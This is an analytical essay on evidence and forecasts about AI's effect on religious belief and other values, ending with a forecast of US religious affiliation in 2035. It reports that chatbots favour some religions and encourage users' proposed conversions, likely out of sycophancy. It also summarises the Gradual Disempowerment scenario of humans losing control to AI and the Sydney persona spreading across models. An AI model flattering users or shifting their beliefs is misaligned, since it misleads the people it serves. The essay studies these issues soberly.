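Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether chatbots favour particular religions. They told 20 models, "I have been [religion A] for my entire life", added that they felt drawn to religion B, and asked each model for its thoughts. They tested all 182 possible switches between 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic, which produced 3,640 replies. Another model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its ratings closely matched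 those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

For each religion, the researchers compared the average rating for joining with the average rating for leaving. If a model averaged 5 when people wanted to become Catholic and 4 when Catholics wanted to leave, it would favour Catholicism by one point. On average, the models favoured Catholics, Sikhs and Bahá'ís, and disfavoured atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. No model openly urged anyone to convert.

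This and the complaint that AI is too secular can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A chatbot may leave God out of a conversation about a funeral and still reply more warmly to someone who wants to become a Catholic than to someone who wants to become an atheist. The Economist found OpenAI's models more secular than the survey respondents of any country. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies that concluded that AI systems leave out religious perspectives when users most need them.

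Most of the models encouraged whatever change the user proposed, while Anthropic's tended to discourage change. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the encouragement may come from models' known tendency to please users. Pew's comparison of 117 countries and territories found that 3.2 people had left religion for each person who had joined. If chatbots made both joining and leaving 10% more common, religion would therefore lose members faster. For every 100 people who would have joined anyway, 10 more would join and 32 more would leave.

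That calculation holds only if a chatbot's advice affects what people do, which Israelsen and colleagues did not test. The best evidence that a conversation with AI can change a firmly held belief concerns conspiracy theories. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* an experiment with about 2,200 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to talk them out of it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

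Religious belief is probably harder to shift in this way. A conspiracy theory usually depends on factual claims that a well-informed opponent can dispute one at a time, but many people believe in God for reasons that have little to do with such evidence. Their families, friends and weekly habits often support the belief too. Costello and his colleagues also instructed their model to argue, which ordinary chatbots rarely do about someone's faith. Still, the experiment shows that deep convictions can change, and researchers could easily repeat it with participants who have asked to discuss their religious doubts.

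### Groups that revere AI

A few people have made AI an object of devotion. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future in the 2010s to prepare for an AI deity, closed it at the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023. The Economist describes Theta Noir, a "spiritual collective" that expects a godlike superintelligence called MENA to arrive and bring humanity "the great upgrade".

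Others don belong to any group. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, discusses users who regard the chatbot as divine. KQED reports on people who began with ordinary chatbot conversations and developed spiritual delusions. Individual cases can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusion or only gave a subject to the delusions of someone who was already becoming ill.

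These reports show that such devotion exists, but not that it is spreading, because nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people involved. Even a new religion with a million followers would be about 0.01% of the world's population, far too few to appear in any national survey. Stark's projections for the Mormons also show how risky it is to assume that a small movement's early growth will continue.

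### How religious bodies have responded

The Vatican has written more about AI than most religious bodies. In January 2025 two of its departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, which considers AI's effects on education, health care, work, relationships and war, and warns against putting something humans made in God's place. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution and AI was bringing another. Zheng and colleagues report that in 2026 Leo warned against relying on AI as an oracle. He also wrote an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has much greater authority in Catholic teaching than *Antiqua et Nova*.

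Most of what the Vatican says about AI concerns work, weapons and human dignity, and it treats unbelief as only one danger among many. Catholics have been quick to defend the role of the clergy, though. In 2024, after a public outcry, Catholic.com removed the clerical title from its AI "priest" within two days of launching it. If churches keep refusing to automate their clergy, the loss of commitment that researchers measured in the two temples will remain rare.

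Protestant bodies have mostly issued general principles on AI. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution that rejected both uncritical enthusiasm and fearful refusal. Simon Cross, the Church of England's AI adviser, told Asia Times that detailed central rules would not suit a church whose congregations differ so much. He prefers ethical principles that each congregation can apply for itself, though he says people keep asking for more specific advice. They may not get it from their own clergy, since only about 12% of American pastors in Barna's research feel prepared to give guidance on AI.

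OpenAI takes much the same position as the churches. Its researchers write that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth" or replace spiritual guidance. But millions of people a week ask its product about beliefs and meaning, and how they use the answers will matter more than the principles OpenAI or the churches state.

### Which findings deserve the most weight

The robot preacher experiments provide the strongest evidence because researchers randomly assigned listeners in a real temple and measured their commitment. They support only a narrow conclusion about who can preach, not one about religion in general. Jackson's experiment with AI news also used random assignment, but its questions can't show whether people lost faith or a text just failed to strengthen it.

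The New Zealand panel is the best evidence of change in ordinary life, since it compares people with their earlier selves over several years. It shows a small association between programming and religious belief, which may have little to do with AI. The comparisons of countries and cities cover far more people but deserve less weight, because places with many robots differ from places with few in many other ways. The Indonesian study also deserves less weight, because its measures of religion changed from one week to the next.

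OpenAI's figures are good evidence that many people discuss religion with chatbots, and the tests by Israelsen and colleagues are good evidence of what chatbots say in reply. Neither can show whether anyone's belief changed. The surveys of trust are weaker evidence, even of people's opinions, and the reports of AI worship don't support any forecast.

To test directly whether AI affects religious belief, researchers could give an AI assistant to randomly chosen people who don't yet use one, then compare their religion with that of a similar group several years later. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in affiliation, in a population where about 70% have a religion, they would need roughly 8,000 people in each group. They would also need to start quickly, because people in the comparison group will soon be using AI too.

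## Applying the record to forecasts of AI's effects on values and institutions

Nobody has yet run a long trial of how AI affects people's beliefs, so forecasters of its cultural effects rely mostly on theory and expert opinion, as most forecasters of religion's decline did. Some forecasts about AI give a number and a year, but the boldest are as hard to check as Engels's forecast of "soon".

### Six forecasts from 2025 and 2026

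In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would take over religion, law and jobs, according to The Christian Post.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people might lose control of their societies without any sudden seizure of power by machines. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea survives only if people pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in the others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money influencing governments and public opinion.

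In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He expects that at work "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

In the winter of 2024–2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked 301 technology experts how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. The experts expected mostly harm to nine traits, including empathy, the sense of purpose, and trust in widely shared values and norms, and mostly benefits for curiosity, decision-making and creative thinking. About 61% thought the overall change would be at least "deep and meaningful".

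The last two forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts for precise forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults by 2030, about two and a half times the current share. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and that most groups of forecasters expect it to be about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advances.

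| Forecast | Measure | Place | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari: AI will take over religion and law | None | Not stated | None | None |
| Kulveit and colleagues: people could lose influence over the economy, culture and states | None | World | None | Total, in the extreme case |
| Narayanan: AI's transformative effects will take time | None | Not stated | "Over decades" | None |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center: AI will mostly harm nine of 12 traits | Traits named but not measured | Not stated | 2035 | "Deep and meaningful" |
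| Tetlock and Karger: more adults will use AI for daily companionship | Share of adults | United States | 2030 | 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: life satisfaction will stay nearly flat | Gallup's 0-to-10 scale | World | 2040 | About 0.1 points |

Only the panel's two forecasts can be fully scored, and neither is about people's values. Someone can talk to an AI companion every day and keep the same opinions about marriage, work and God. The life satisfaction forecast is for almost no change, which is sensible because the score has barely moved in over a decade.

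The Elon experts named values but did not say how to measure them. Half of them expected AI to change what it means to be human for better and for worse about equally, a forecast that almost any outcome would confirm. American adults were more pessimistic in a survey described in Elon University's *Poll*, expecting more harm than benefit to all 12 traits. They disagree with the experts about curiosity, but nobody has said what test would show in 2035 which group was right.

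Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk without predicting when it will happen, so it would be unfair to judge them by the same standard as Woolston. But one could derive scoreable forecasts from their argument. They note that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and in their scenario this share gradually falls toward zero. A forecast that it will be below 50% by 2035 could turn out wrong long before anyone could judge whether humanity had lost control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Stark and Yang made a similar assumption about the growth of churches.

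### Why plausible mechanisms predict opposite effects

Existential security theory predicts that religion will weaken if AI makes people richer and healthier, but strengthen if AI takes their jobs. The panel's forecasts don't settle which effect would be larger. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by about 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. But most of these countries are already secure, and if Molteni's staircase model of security is right, more wealth will hardly affect religion there.

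More security could matter most in poorer countries, but the forecasts for them are mixed. The median expert expects developing economies to grow by close to 6% a year even with rapid AI progress, about the same rate as in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that AI would block the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs to better ones. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Many of those deaths occur in very religious African countries, so AI could make childhood safer there, which may start a secular transition.

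Neither effect is likely to be quick. People in the long-running British survey did not become more religious when their incomes fell, so mass layoffs would not necessarily raise church attendance.

Schools are hard to forecast for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in public education partly because they needed educated workers to compete economically. If employers prefer machines, governments and families have less reason to pay for long schooling. But parents will still want somewhere safe to send their children, a richer state can afford more teachers, and people who can't find work may stay in education longer. A forecaster would also have to choose a measure, because pupils could spend as many years in school but learn much less.

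Forecasts of AI's effect on religion depend partly on its effect on schooling. Hungerman estimated that an extra year of schooling in Canada lowered religious affiliation by about four percentage points. If the effect also works in reverse, which nobody has tested, losing a year of schooling to AI would raise affiliation by about the same amount.

The value people place on work could also change in either direction. If machines do most paid jobs, people may stop judging themselves and others by occupation. Or the remaining jobs may gain prestige because they are scarce, as places at famous universities do. Some of the panel's forecasters expect AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose", which would happen only if people still valued work after losing it. Children who grow up without expecting a career might not miss one. The World Values Survey already includes a question on how important work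 is in people's lives, so a forecaster could predict the share of Americans who will answer "very important" in 2035.

When two mechanisms with opposite effects both seem plausible and nobody has measured either, the best central forecast is usually the baseline. The forecaster should widen the range around it, since either mechanism could prove strong.

### The case for learning from religion

Religion's decline is a useful guide to forecasting other values that change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Religion declined in Western countries mainly because each generation passed on less of it than it had received, and new technology can't change how today's 50-year-olds were raised. If people also learn to value work or trust strangers mainly as children, AI's full effect on these values won't appear until the children now growing up with it are adults. The panel's forecasters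 noted that the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and recent inflation had done little to change the world's average life satisfaction. A new technology might do little to change it either.

The history of religion also lends some support to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues describe machines taking over from people much as Bryan Wilson described secular specialists taking over from the clergy. As Casanova noted, the change in institutions spread much further than the decline in personal belief. If AI follows the same course, it will change institutions in far more countries than it changes people's private values.

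A culture can thrive while having little influence on the society around it. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, because artists have modern tools and can reach a wide audience, yet these cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could flourish in the same way while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and a survey of values might then show no change.

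### The case against the analogy

AI is spreading much faster than schooling or wealth did. ChatGPT gained about 900 million weekly users in a little over three years, while the secular transition Voas describes takes about 200 years. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this speed gives people less time to develop resistance to harmful ideas, as they slowly did with spam and online propaganda.

AI also talks to adults directly, so it could change people of all ages at about the same time. Some attitudes do move that way. Pew Research Center (2025) found that between February 2024 and February 2025, the share of Americans who thought religion was gaining influence rose by at least 10 points in every age group. Religious affiliation hardly changed over that year. Opinions about public life can therefore shift within a year even when affiliation does not, so the history of affiliation is a poor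 guide to how fast those opinions will change.

Another difference is that AI can spread beliefs as well as weaken them. A physics textbook may weaken a reader's faith in miracles, but an AI system can also comfort the reader and suggest another religion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for living followers used to limit the most destructive ideologies. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, an ideology might survive even while it ruins the people who believe in it.

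Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread from one AI system to another, but people did much of the spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

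AI may also act inside institutions. Science changed what judges and teachers knew, but they still made the decisions. If software summarized the evidence and drafted the rulings for human judges, the outcomes of cases might change even if the judges' values didn't. AI could also make governments harder to resist. The Iranian clergy need millions of people to obey and work for them, so the loss of public support since 2015 endangers them. A government that relied on machines for its revenue and policing could ignore public opinion more safely.

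The main answer to these points is that Narayanan expects change to be slow, since offices, courts and schools usually take much longer to reorganize around a technology than individuals take to try it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow start would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because its effects may speed up later. The objection is fair, because a straight line and an S-curve gave almost the same forecast for 2020 in the Dutch data, and the early years of AI could fit a slow path and an accelerating one equally well.

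The analogy with religious decline seems strong for identities and habits that people acquire in childhood. It is weaker for opinions about public life, and weakest for decisions inside institutions, where AI can have an effect before anyone changes their mind. Comparing age groups would help test this. If AI changes values mainly through upbringing, people over 30 today should change little by 2035. If conversation with AI changes values directly, heavy users of every age should change more than similar people who rarely use it.

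### American religious affiliation in 2035

Religious affiliation in the United States is a good subject for a trial forecast because Pew measures it every year. In the 2026 survey, 40% of adults were Protestant, 21% Catholic and 9% of another faith, according to Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*. In total, 70% had a religion, 28% had none and 2% didn't answer.

The simplest baseline is no change, which gives 70% in 2035.

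Another baseline is the earlier trend. In 2007, 16.1% of Americans were unaffiliated and 0.8% didn't know or wouldn't say (Pew Research Center, 2015), which leaves 83.1% with a religion. By 2020, 71% had one. That is a fall of 0.93 points a year, or 8.4 points in nine years, so the trend gives about 62% in 2035. The switch from telephone to online interviews doesn't seem to explain this rate, because affiliation fell just as fast between 2007 and 2014, when Pew conducted both surveys by telephone.

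A third baseline assumes that nobody changes religion, while older Americans die and younger ones turn 18 at the recent pace. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) found that 43% of adults aged 18 to 24 were unaffiliated, compared with 13% of those aged 74 and over. For stability to last, it concludes, either today's young adults must become more religious as they age or a more religious generation must follow them. The political scientist Ryan Burge expects neither, and told the National Catholic Reporter that the plateau is "the calm before the storm". Under this baseline, the national share of adults with a religion falls by about three points, to 67%.

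The size of any AI effect is a guess. Jackson and colleagues found that religion's importance fell by about 3% a decade in countries with many robots. Suppose that AI raises or lowers American religious affiliation by three percentage points a decade, or 2.7 points by 2035.

| Baseline | Without an AI effect | AI weakens religion | AI strengthens religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2026 | 70% | 67% | 73% |
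| Generational replacement only | 67% | 64% | 69% |
| Trend of 2007–2020 resumes | 62% | 59% | 64% |

A national figure of 67% in 2035 could mean that AI had weakened religion, or that AI had no effect and the change came from older Americans dying. A figure of 64% could mean that AI had either weakened religion or strengthened it. The baselines differ by eight points, three times the assumed effect of AI, so we can't tell from the national figure alone whether AI had any influence.

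Even 2.7 points is probably too much to expect for affiliation. The automation studies measured how important religion was to people or whether they believed in God, not whether they belonged to a religion. Stolz and colleagues propose that religion becomes less important to people before they stop identifying with it. If AI made religion matter less to Americans, many might still call themselves Catholic or Baptist in 2035.

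Pew's yearly survey might miss a change of this size. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of plus or minus 1.8 points for a sample of 5,511 adults. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A real change of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the change would have to be about 3.6 points, which would take 12 years at 0.3 points a year.

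An effect limited to young adults would be even harder to detect. The 2026 survey included only 540 adults under 30, so a change between two surveys would have to be about 7.5 percentage points to stand out from sampling error.

Larger surveys can detect smaller changes. Pew interviewed 36,908 people for its 2023–24 study, which had a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. Two studies of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.6 points between them. PRRI surveys a similar number of people. But even a precise measurement of change doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

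The importance people place on religion, which the automation studies did measure, is less steady than affiliation. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who called religion very important fell from 45% in 2020 to 41% in 2021 and was back at 43% in 2025. The samples were large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the 2021 fall. That drop, in one pandemic year, was larger than the one the supposed AI effect would cause in a decade. Forecasters would get quite different trends depending on whether they started from 2020 or 2021.

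The forecast also has to specify which survey it refers to. According to the news site Zeale, Pew and PRRI both found that 28% of Americans had no religion in 2025, while Gallup found 24%. Gallup's figure was a record high, up from 21% or 22% in the previous four years, so someone who followed only Gallup might think religion's decline had already resumed.

A reasonable forecast is that Pew's 2035 survey will find that 67% of American adults have a religion, with an 80% chance that the figure will be between 60% and 72%. The central figure assumes generational replacement and no AI effect. The range covers all three baselines and ordinary sampling error, but its exact width is a judgement. Pew's demographers missed by almost 11 points over the decade after 2010. Someone who expects AI to weaken religion might just as legitimately forecast 65%, but a single survey in 2035 would be unlikely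 to show which forecast was better.
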